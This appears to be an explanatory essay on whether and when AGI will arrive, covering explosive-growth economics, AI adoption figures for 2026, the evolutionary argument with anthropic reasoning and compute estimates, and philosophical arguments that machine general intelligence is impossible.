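Suppose every dollar's worth of machines and AI workers produces 50 cents of output a year, and the economy invests 40% of its output in more of them. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock grows by 20% a year, and output grows with it. The growth rate stays at 20% because the thousandth AI worker has as much equipment as the first. If some of the AI workers do research and raise the 50 cents to 60, growth rises to 24%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as restoring increasing returns to scale. They also expect the AI workforce to expand quickly,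 and output to make a large one-off jump if most jobs are automated within a short period.

The main objection is that some tasks will stay hard to automate. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, of which AI can do 90 and only people can do 10. Even if the AI works instantly and for free, the product still takes 10 hours of human work, so output per worker can rise at most tenfold. In general, if people must do a fraction *h* of the work, the limit is 1/*h*. A smarter AI raises this limit only if it can take over some of the remaining tasks.

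*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises work by the economist Charles Jones on this problem, which he calls weak links. He connects it to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of spending to shift toward whatever is hardest to produce more efficiently. As AI makes reports and software almost free, people will spend more of their money on what remains scarce, such as housing or personal care. The economy's growth then depends more and more on its slowest parts.

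But a bottleneck slows growth only while it lasts. If people must do 40% of the work this year, 20% next year and 10% the year after, the limit on output per worker rises from 2.5 times to 5 and then to 10, doubling each year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes another, more rigorous model in which growth can also explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

AGI alone probably wouldn't remove all of these bottlenecks, since it covers only intellectual work. Someone or something would still have to pour concrete and lift patients, and laws that require a doctor's signature would still apply however good the machine is. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that none decisively rules it out. They call such growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for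 human labour, but they don't think anyone should be confident of it, because land, energy and capital may be hard to expand quickly. Their assessment seems about right. Broadly substituting for human labour is also much more demanding than passing for AGI on a test.

### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for fast diffusion, because AI is unusually good at it and programmers adopt new tools early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, follows a company that set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, rose to 2.09 times their earlier number. As the title indicates, people struggled to review the changes as quickly as AI could write them.

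Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026).

By the bottleneck formula, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30% rise in releases would mean coding had been about 36% of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and programmers may write more code than a release needs. Still, design, testing and approval seem to account for much of the work, and future agents may be able to do some of that too.

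The missing downloads are a different kind of limit, one that better programming can't remove. People have only so much time to try new apps, so a thousand extra apps may just compete for the same users.

### Adoption, revenue and jobs in 2026

Large companies are adopting agents quickly without yet earning much from them. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since factory owners also gained little from new motors while they kept their old belts. But the figures would look the same if agents weren't very useful. The next few years should help show which explanation is right, because firms that have reorganised should start to profit,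 whereas firms that find agents useless should stop paying for them.

Adoption is lower across all American firms. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on a US Census Bureau question that stayed the same. At that rate, half of firms would use AI in under five years. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from 5% of factory power to half. But a firm can count as an AI user if only a few of its employees use a chatbot, whereas the figure for motors measures how much of the work they did. Measured by how much work it does, AI may be much further behind.

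The best evidence for rapid diffusion is AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current revenue scaled up to a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In late September 2026, Axios reported that it was nearly $70 billion, citing anonymous sources. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Clubic reported in May that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of eightyfold in the first quarter.

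These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is spreading no faster than earlier technologies, because customers don't usually pay this much for something they never use. AI Futures Project suggested willingness to pay as the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users. It is a better measure than the number of people who have tried a chatbot, but some of the spending is surely experimental, and a firm can pay for AI for a year or two before learning whether it was worth the money.

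The two companies' combined revenue is also still small, at about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of the $120 trillion world economy. If it tripled every year for three years, it would reach about 3% of today's world output. The spending could therefore be growing very fast and still be too small to show up clearly in national productivity figures, as steam was before 1830.

Jobs have changed less than you might expect from the revenue. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found no widespread displacement, but it did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Young workers may be the first to feel a change that later reaches everyone. But firms can also stop hiring beginners long before they can replace experienced staff, because beginners' tasks are often the easiest to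 describe and check.

Narayanan uses radiology to warn against concluding too quickly that AI will replace workers because it can do their tasks. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's World Bank slides show the profession growing for decades to come, and he says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists do any particular thing better than AI. He concludes that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If he is right, the share of tasks that AI can do, which is the first input in Acemoglu's calculation, is a poor guide to how many people AI will replace.

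## The argument from human evolution

Even if firms take decades to adopt AI, engineers may still build AGI. One of the oldest reasons to expect it is that evolution has already produced general intelligence once. Mutation and natural selection created the human brain without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, ought to be able to build something equivalent. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976 and compared it to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy things could fly long before people built aeroplanes.

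The best-known version comes from a philosopher, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers defines human-level AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average person. He judges intelligence only by what a system does, so he doesn't have to settle whether it would be conscious. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at more than half.

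He also offers a stricter first premise, that evolution produced human intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Someone could reject it by holding that evolution had supernatural help, that minds aren't mechanical, or that human intelligence took an extraordinary amount of luck, and the last of these is the most serious objection.

A blogger at Rationally Speaking (2009), who heard Chalmers present an early version, objected that if anything can count as prevention, the claim that AI will arrive unless prevented is trivially true. The published version counts only things that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. If well-funded engineers kept trying for centuries in peacetime and failed, the second premise would be false. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources might or might not count as prevention. This ambiguity matters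 because nobody knows how much computation AGI requires.

### From possible to soon

The argument can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that a machine with general intelligence is possible, because ordinary physical processes have already produced general intelligence in humans. People who deny that minds are mechanical reject even this conclusion. The strong conclusion is that engineers will build such a machine soon.

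Moravec's comparison with flight supports the weak conclusion much better than the strong one. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone flew a powered aeroplane, and watching them didn't help anyone predict when that would happen. Engineers still can't reproduce some of evolution's oldest products. A bacterium can build a copy of itself from sugar and a few salts, and no machine can do the same. But engineers have also done things that evolution never did. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives the examples of supersonic flight and nuclear fission.

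Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, describe two ways to get from evolution to the strong conclusion. The first is to argue that if blind search could find a design for intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it before long. This needs some separate reason to trust the engineers. (If you trusted them to solve even problems that defeat blind search, you could leave evolution out of the argument.) The second is to repeat the search by running something like natural selection on very fast computers until it produces a system as intelligent as a person.

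Both arguments assume that intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce. Human existence doesn't prove this.

### Planets with nobody to ask the question

Suppose a billion planets have life. If intelligence evolves on one in a thousand of them, there are a million civilisations. If it evolves on one in a billion, there is only one. In both cases, everyone who studies their own planet's history finds that intelligence evolved there, because the planets where it didn't evolve have nobody to study them.

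This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. It matters to engineers because rerunning Earth's history would produce intelligence about once in a thousand attempts on the first hypothesis, but only once in a billion on the second. Shulman and Bostrom consider a far more extreme case, in which intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000.

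Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without any animals that use it, so the existence of bats is good evidence that it isn't. But people could never have found themselves on a planet where intelligence hadn't evolved, so human intelligence isn't the same kind of evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

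### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Philosophers disagree about what you can infer from your own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as though you were a random member of a group of observers called your reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, your existence should make you favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

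Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this. Later you learn your room number is between 1 and 10.

| Rule | Chance of heads before you learn your room number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 50% | 99% |
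| SSA with SIA | 1% | 50% |

Under the SSA alone, waking up is no evidence about how the coin landed, because you would expect to be in some room either way. A low room number is evidence for heads, because everyone has a low number after heads, but only one person in a hundred does after tails. Adding the SIA makes tails start out a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The low room number then cancels this advantage.

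If the two hypotheses about the billion planets start at even odds, the odds stay even under the SSA with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class. Under the SIA, the hypothesis with a million civilisations becomes about a million times as likely as the hypothesis with one.

That would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose all the other evidence made the one-in-10^1000 case a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a believer in the SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve. A believer who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many people like themselves would also have to become certain that they live in one. Some philosophers accept these results. But the SIA seems a poor basis for a forecast about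 engineering, because almost no discovery in biology could overturn it.

The SSA leaves more room for evidence, because the selection effect guarantees only that each civilisation will find whatever intelligence requires in its own ancestry. It doesn't determine what evolved on other branches of the tree of life or when each step happened.

### Octopuses and crows

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use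 tools.

Octopuses and humans evolved similar abilities in separate lineages, which biologists call convergent evolution. Human existence didn't depend on octopuses becoming intelligent, so the selection effect can't explain their intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count it as evidence that considerable intelligence can evolve from a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck.

But these animals all inherited neurons, which evolved only once, and they may have inherited other lucky advantages that nobody has noticed. The eyes of humans, octopuses and flies look very different, yet they all depend on light-sensitive proteins and a control gene from a shared ancestor. An octopus's brain may also be like a chess program, very good at what it does but impossible to build up into something like a human mind.

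Only one living species has reached human-level intelligence, which is more troubling for the argument. Humans may be the reason, since they outlived every other hominid and became the dominant tool-users. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even if intelligence evolves easily. The absence of a rival species is therefore only weak evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve.

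### What the timing shows

Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this near-coincidence needs explaining, because nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, observers would probably find themselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that observers exist only on the few planets where it evolved in time.

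In his model, intelligence requires a few hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares these steps to locks. Suppose someone has an hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we look only at the successful attempts. Even if a lock would take a million years to pick on average, the person will have opened it in something like 12 to 18 minutes, because otherwise the hour would have run out. We therefore can't learn much from the times about how hard the hard locks are. But the time left at the end tends to be about as long as the gap between one hard lock and the next, so we can use it to estimate roughly how many hard locks there were.

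If intelligence needs n hard steps and they all happen within the habitable period, the chance that they all happen within the first fraction f of that period is f^n. For Earth, f is about 0.8. The chance of finishing this early is 80% with one hard step, 51% with three, 21% with seven and only 1% with twenty. Evolution therefore probably didn't need dozens of these unlikely steps. Hard steps should also lie far apart, so more than one is very unlikely to have happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

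The hard step could be the one from an ape's mind to a human mind, which would weaken the evolutionary argument. A forum post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, suggests that this change happened too quickly to have been a hard step. That follows only if the step required something new in apes. If earlier animals could also have taken it, it may have been possible for hundreds of millions of years before it happened, and so could still have been hard.

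Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. They think the early Earth was unfit for complex cells, animals and people, and that each could evolve only once the environment had changed enough. They offer this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have disproved it. Watson defends Carter in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), partly on the grounds that rare intelligence is the simplest explanation of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens. But Mills and colleagues point out that most scientists who look for aliens aren't puzzled by the lack of signs, because they have searched so little.

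For AI, where the hard steps occurred matters more than how many there were. Engineers don't have to invent the living cell or wait for the atmosphere to change, because they already have computers. A hard step would be a bigger problem for them if it lay in the design of the first nervous systems or between clever animals and people. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes a hard step between the first nervous systems and clever animals unlikely, but it is little help in judging whether either of those other steps was hard. Shulman and Bostrom find that the evidence under the SSA is mixed, with perhaps moderate support for the evolutionary argument, which seems about right.

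### How much computation evolution used

Anyone who wanted to repeat evolution's search on a computer would need to know how large it was. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to add up the computation in every animal brain since the first neurons:

1. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. Most animals have tiny nervous systems, so Cotra treats the nematode, a small worm, as the average ancestor. She assumes that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time.
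3. The best-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons. Cotra assumes that each animal performs 10^4 FLOP a second.
4. Multiplying 10^21 by 10^4 gives 10^25 FLOP a second, and multiplying that by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

These numbers are very rough. Six hundred million years is nearer to 2 × 10^16 seconds, but an error of that size hardly matters compared with the assumptions about neurons. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons alive at any time at about 10^25, and a very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second it simulates. Over a billion years, that comes to about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, or 3,000 times Cotra's figure. A model that reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically would multiply the total by another 1,200. In 2012 they concluded that even a century of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, wouldn't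 make a straightforward simulation practical.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, used a different method, converting the energy that Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. This gave upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although their report is a draft and any such conversion depends on a guess about how much computation a brain does.

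### Twenty years of fivefold growth

The largest published estimate for a training run in 2025 is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra estimates that all the animal brains on Earth together performed that much computation every 50 seconds.

10^41 is larger than 5 × 10^26 by a factor of 2 × 10^14. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, they would close that gap in log(2 × 10^14) ÷ log(5) years, or about 20, around 2045. If they only doubled every year, it would take 48 years.

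Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports slower growth in computation, of 3.6 times a year, which would take 26 years. But it adds that better algorithms make each unit of computation three times as effective every year. Counting both, progress is nearly elevenfold a year and the gap closes in 14 years. (The article gives evolution's total as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure in Cotra's report, which would add about four years to the 14.)

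Growth in raw computation almost certainly can't continue that far. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and, by Cotra's estimate, performs 10^15 FLOP a second. A computer as efficient as a brain would need 2 × 10^27 joules to perform 10^41 FLOP. To finish in four months, it would need about a thousand times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Animals could do this much computation on sunlight only because they had hundreds of millions of years. Unless computers become vastly more efficient than brains, engineers will have to close most of the gap with better methods.

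Cotra doesn't expect anyone to need the full 10^41. She places it close to the top of a range, with a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough to train a transformative AI model with 2020 methods. Her other estimates start from the human brain, the human genome and a human lifetime. Several of them depend on how long developers must wait to find out whether a model has done well, because slower feedback means each training example takes more computation.

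| What training might have to match | FLOP needed | Cotra's probability | Years of fivefold growth after 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's learning up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 2 |
| A brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 6 |
| The information in the human genome, with feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 10 |
| A brain-sized network with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 11 |
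| A brain-sized network with feedback after hours to decades | 10^38 | 15% | 16 |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 20 |
| More than any of these | Unknown | 10% | Unknown |

The first row allows for machines learning less efficiently than people. A brain that performed 10^15 FLOP a second for a billion seconds would use only 10^24 FLOP, less than some companies already use to train a model. The probabilities are Cotra's judgements and don't follow from any formula. Still, the table shows that the strong conclusion depends little on repeating evolution. Ten more years of the fivefold trend would be enough to cover three of the rows.

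### Why the estimate may be too high

Natural selection was a wasteful way to produce intelligence, partly because it didn't favor intelligence for its own sake. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of the selection went into contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Selection also had to keep removing the same lethal mutations as they reappeared. A better brain could be a disadvantage, because it used more energy and took longer to mature, and in a dangerous place an animal might not live long enough to benefit from learning.

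Engineers can avoid much of this waste because they have a goal. They can test for reasoning directly, make the tests gradually harder and stop when a line of work fails. Cotra adds that the number of animals alive depended on how much food and space they had, and was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or even 10^25, and they know of no good way to choose between these figures. A reduction by a factor of 10^10 would bring Cotra's total down to 10^31 FLOP, which is six years away at fivefold annual growth.

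Engineers can also study and copy existing brains, while evolution started without any. If neuroscientists learned how the brain gets so much from so little data, programmers could use that method without having to search for it. Chalmers extends this idea in a separate argument for AI, in which engineers simulate a whole brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.

### Why it may be too low

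Cotra's estimate counts the computation done by animals' brains but leaves out their bodies and surroundings. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a simulation would need these too. He quotes Alexey Guzey's point that nobody knows how to make the right neurons fire without first working out what the animal would have encountered.

The extra computation depends on how realistic the simulated surroundings must be. Cotra allows each worm 10^4 FLOP a second. If simulating its patch of soil took another million FLOP a second, the total would rise about a hundredfold, to 10^43 FLOP, and computation growing fivefold a year would take about three more years to reach it. If the simulation had to model every atom in the soil, the project would be hopeless. But one commenter on Sempere's essay thinks that AI systems might instead play fairly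 simple games for a very long time. That seems more likely to work than an exact simulation of the Cambrian sea, though nobody has shown that simple games can produce general intelligence.

The selection effect could add much more to the compute required. If intelligence evolves on only one living planet in a billion, a single simulated Earth would almost certainly fail to produce it. Simulating a billion Earths would take 10^50 FLOP.

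If the difficulty comes from several hard steps, however, running one planet for longer takes less computation than running many planets, as a discussion under *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* points out. With n hard steps, the chance of success rises with the nth power of the time available, as long as that chance is still small. Suppose the chance on a planet like Earth is one in 10^20. If there are ten hard steps, a run 100 times as long raises the chance by a factor of 100^10, or 10^20, so success becomes fairly likely. If the same overall odds come from a single hard step, the run would have to be 10^20 times as long.

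### Bodies, survival and text

Evolution tested whole animals by whether they survived and had offspring in a real environment, while today's AI developers mostly score text, programs and answers. Survival was a noisy test, since a clever animal could still die of an infection, but an animal that was badly wrong about food or predators soon died. A language model's training penalty falls whenever it predicts people's words better, whether or not it could act on them.

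Engineers could also test robots in the real world, but the robots would have to learn in real time. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important stages of evolution this way might take millions of years.

Engineers can use human text, which evolution lacked. Natural selection had to produce creatures capable of language, arithmetic and logic before anyone could write these things down, whereas a language model can learn much of this from the written results. GPT-3, a 2020 model, was trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra puts at about a hundred lifetimes of reading. If companies had to match evolution step for step, they would have something less capable than a jellyfish. Human text probably explains much of why they can instead get a program that writes software with the equivalent of 50 seconds of evolution.

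Language models are also weaker evidence for the evolutionary argument than they first appear, because they learn from text. People wrote that text, so the models start from intelligence that evolution had already produced, and their success doesn't show that blind search finds intelligence easily. If Sutton is right that people share most of their intelligence with squirrels, text may also leave most of it out.

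Octopuses, crows and mammals all evolved flexible, practical intelligence from the same wormlike beginnings, so it probably didn't take extraordinary luck. That is some reason to think that engineers can supply this missing part. Only one living species has human-level reasoning, but people have written down more of it than of any other part of intelligence. Engineers may therefore have the most help with the step that was hardest for evolution, and less with practical knowledge like the crow's understanding of wire, which took several lineages hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

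## Arguments that no machine can have general intelligence

The evolutionary argument assumes that human intelligence came from ordinary physical processes and that people can build a machine to match it. Four arguments challenge these assumptions. If any of them were sound, it wouldn't matter how much computation evolution used.

| Argument from | What it denies | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
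| Gödel's theorem | That a computer program could match a mathematician's insight | AGI on any computer |
| Bodily know-how | That programmers can write down what skilled people know | Rule-based AGI, and perhaps any AGI without a body |
| Complex systems | That engineers can model the world well enough to build a mind | Any machine as capable as an insect |
| Computational complexity | That a machine can learn human behaviour from data in a feasible time | AGI through machine learning |

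John Searle's Chinese Room, the best-known philosophical argument about AI, concerns whether a program understands anything, not what a machine can do.

### Truths that a formal system cannot prove

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. He showed how to construct, for each such system, a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". Because the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

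The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds therefore aren't machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Suppose that a program, F, captures everything a certain mathematician could ever prove:

1. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own sentence G.
2. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true.
3. So she can establish something that F can't, and F doesn't capture everything she can prove.

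The trouble is in step 2. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be a full description of her mathematical thinking, so she would have to know that her thinking never leads to a contradiction, which nobody knows about themselves. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from logical laws he took to be obvious, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that they contradicted each other. F would also be enormously complicated, and the mathematician might have no way to find out which program describes her thinking.

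Lucas replied that people who make mistakes aren't inconsistent in the way a formal system can be. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but a mathematician who finds one looks for the error instead of concluding that 2 + 2 = 5. This is true, but a program can do the same, and one that sometimes asserts falsehoods and later withdraws them isn't the kind of system Gödel's theorem limits. Alan Turing had made a similar point in 1947, when he said that a machine can't be intelligent if people expect it to be infallible.

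Some researchers still apply Gödel's result to AI, but not always to argue that people are special. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies it to language models and concedes that human mathematical reasoning, if it is a finite formal system, has the same limit.

Penrose's position is narrower than Lucas's because he argues only against computers, not every possible machine. He accepts that brains are physical and thinks they use some process, probably connected with quantum gravity, that no computer can simulate. Few neuroscientists agree. If he were right, engineers might still be able to build a machine that used the same process.

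### Know-how without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had misunderstood what a skill is. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most of them were writing programs that applied explicit rules to explicit facts. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus argued that people rarely act this way. Most adults know how close to stand to a stranger, but they don't consult a rule and would struggle to state one.

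Writing down the missing rules doesn't solve the problem, because rules have exceptions. "Stop at a red light" doesn't apply when a police officer waves you through. That exception has its own exceptions, since the officer might be an actor in a film. At some point a driver has to see what matters without relying on a rule. Dreyfus thought people could do this because they have bodies and needs, and because they grew up among other people.

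Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, but a learning system doesn't need anyone to write the rules. He denied that skilled behaviour came from rules like the ones programmers were writing. He never denied that it could obey physical laws, and a neural network follows a mathematical formula in the same sense that a planet in its orbit does.

Dreyfus extended his objections to neural networks in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of his book. He argued that any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network may learn one that no person would. He retold a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to find tanks in army photographs. It learned to sort the pictures by weather instead, because the photographers had taken those with tanks on a different kind of day. Dreyfus argued that a network would need human desires and something like a human body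 to generalise as people do.

Language models are evidence against the strong version of this claim. People's writing contains a great deal about what they find relevant, and models learn much of it without a body. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat had already cited a human example, Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was born blind and couldn't use her hands, but she had learned an enormous amount from books read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had a body with feelings and a place among other people. That's fair, but her case suggests that general intelligence needs much less bodily skill than he had implied.

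His objection is strongest for skills that nobody has described, such as an experienced nurse's sense of which patients are getting worse. Even for these skills, developers can train systems on video or give them robot bodies, and test whether that is enough.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, use insect-level intelligence as their minimum standard for machines. They borrow a definition from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around a changing environment and sense it well enough to stay alive and reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith reason that if engineers can't build an artificial ant, they can't build an artificial person either.

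They call anything that engineers build a logic system. Animals, the weather and conversations are complex systems, which differ in three ways:

| Property | Logic system, such as a missile in flight | Complex system, such as city traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Variables needed to describe it | Fixed | New ones can appear at any time |
| Behaviour over a long period | Follows a stable statistical pattern | Erratic, so past records aren't representative |
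| Effect of its surroundings | Little, within normal limits | They can change how the parts interact |

To build a machine that can cope with something, an engineer needs a mathematical model of it, and the model needs a fixed set of variables. Machine learning builds the model from data, but the data must represent what the machine will meet later. Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems provide neither a fixed set of variables nor representative data. In their example, a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco may meet a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball. They also say that a chatbot trained on recorded conversations will soon fail at some conversation in a way that shows it can't meet basic human expectations.

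These claims are unusually easy to test, and they have held up poorly. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith could fairly write that chatbots still struggled to book a hotel room. Since then, chatbots have learned to hold long conversations on almost any subject, and Waymo, Google's sister company, has carried paying passengers through San Francisco without a driver. The chatbots still make odd mistakes, and Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps and occasional advice from remote staff. But training on unrepresentative data has clearly not been the barrier that the argument requires. People also learn from unrepresentative data, since their childhood experiences differ from much of what they encounter later.

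The argument goes wrong because it requires too much prediction, as Rapaport (2023) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* against Landgrebe and Smith's later book on the subject. People don't make exact predictions when they drive or talk. A self-driving car can be as good as a human driver without being perfectly safe, as long as it doesn't have serious accidents more often overall, even if some of its accidents are of a new kind.

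A machine that repeatedly measures its surroundings can also rely on very short predictions. Suppose the error in a car's forecast of the traffic doubles every second. After 30 seconds, the initial error has grown by a factor of 2^30, or about a billion, and the forecast is useless. But if the car measures the traffic again every tenth of a second, the error grows by only about 7% between measurements. The car still has to plan a few seconds ahead, but it can revise the plan after each measurement.

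Rapaport also rejects the book's premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. Most AI researchers want a system that does what a brain does, by whatever method works. He quotes John McCarthy, a founder of the field: "I don't care about biology. I care about intelligence." Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever model a brain accurately, that would be no more of an obstacle to AGI than the difficulty of modelling a bird's muscles was to the aeroplane.

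Landgrebe and Smith also base their case on the mathematics that exists today. They allow that better methods might appear, but only if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally. Rapaport replies that they haven't shown that other kinds of model are impossible. He adds that the textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute Chalmers's version of the evolutionary argument. They accept that evolution produced human intelligence but deny that people can therefore produce AI, because nobody knows how to engineer an animal's drive to survive or how to reproduce evolutionary pressure. This objection would matter if engineers had to rerun evolution, but Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that emulating intelligence would be much easier than emulating evolution, which is a reason for engineers to try emulating intelligence directly.

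### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that thinking is a kind of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour exists. But they claim to have proved that nobody can find such a program through machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect flawless examples of situations and of what people did in them. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation, s, is a string of n ones and zeros. Out of a set B of possible behaviours, a smaller set B_s is human-like in that situation. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

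Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The program has to choose a human-like behaviour slightly more often than a random choice would. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. The margin, ε(n), can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With a margin of 1/n² and situations 100 bits long (n = 100), a success rate of 1.01% would be enough. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't even have to produce such a program every time.

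The theorem is that no tractable method can do this. A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to work out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard. Computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP-hard problems have no tractable solution. The argument then runs as follows:

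1. Suppose a tractable method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the puzzle's examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
5. This would be a tractable way to solve the puzzle. Since there isn't one, no tractable method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.

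Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like but will be wrong in exponentially many situations.

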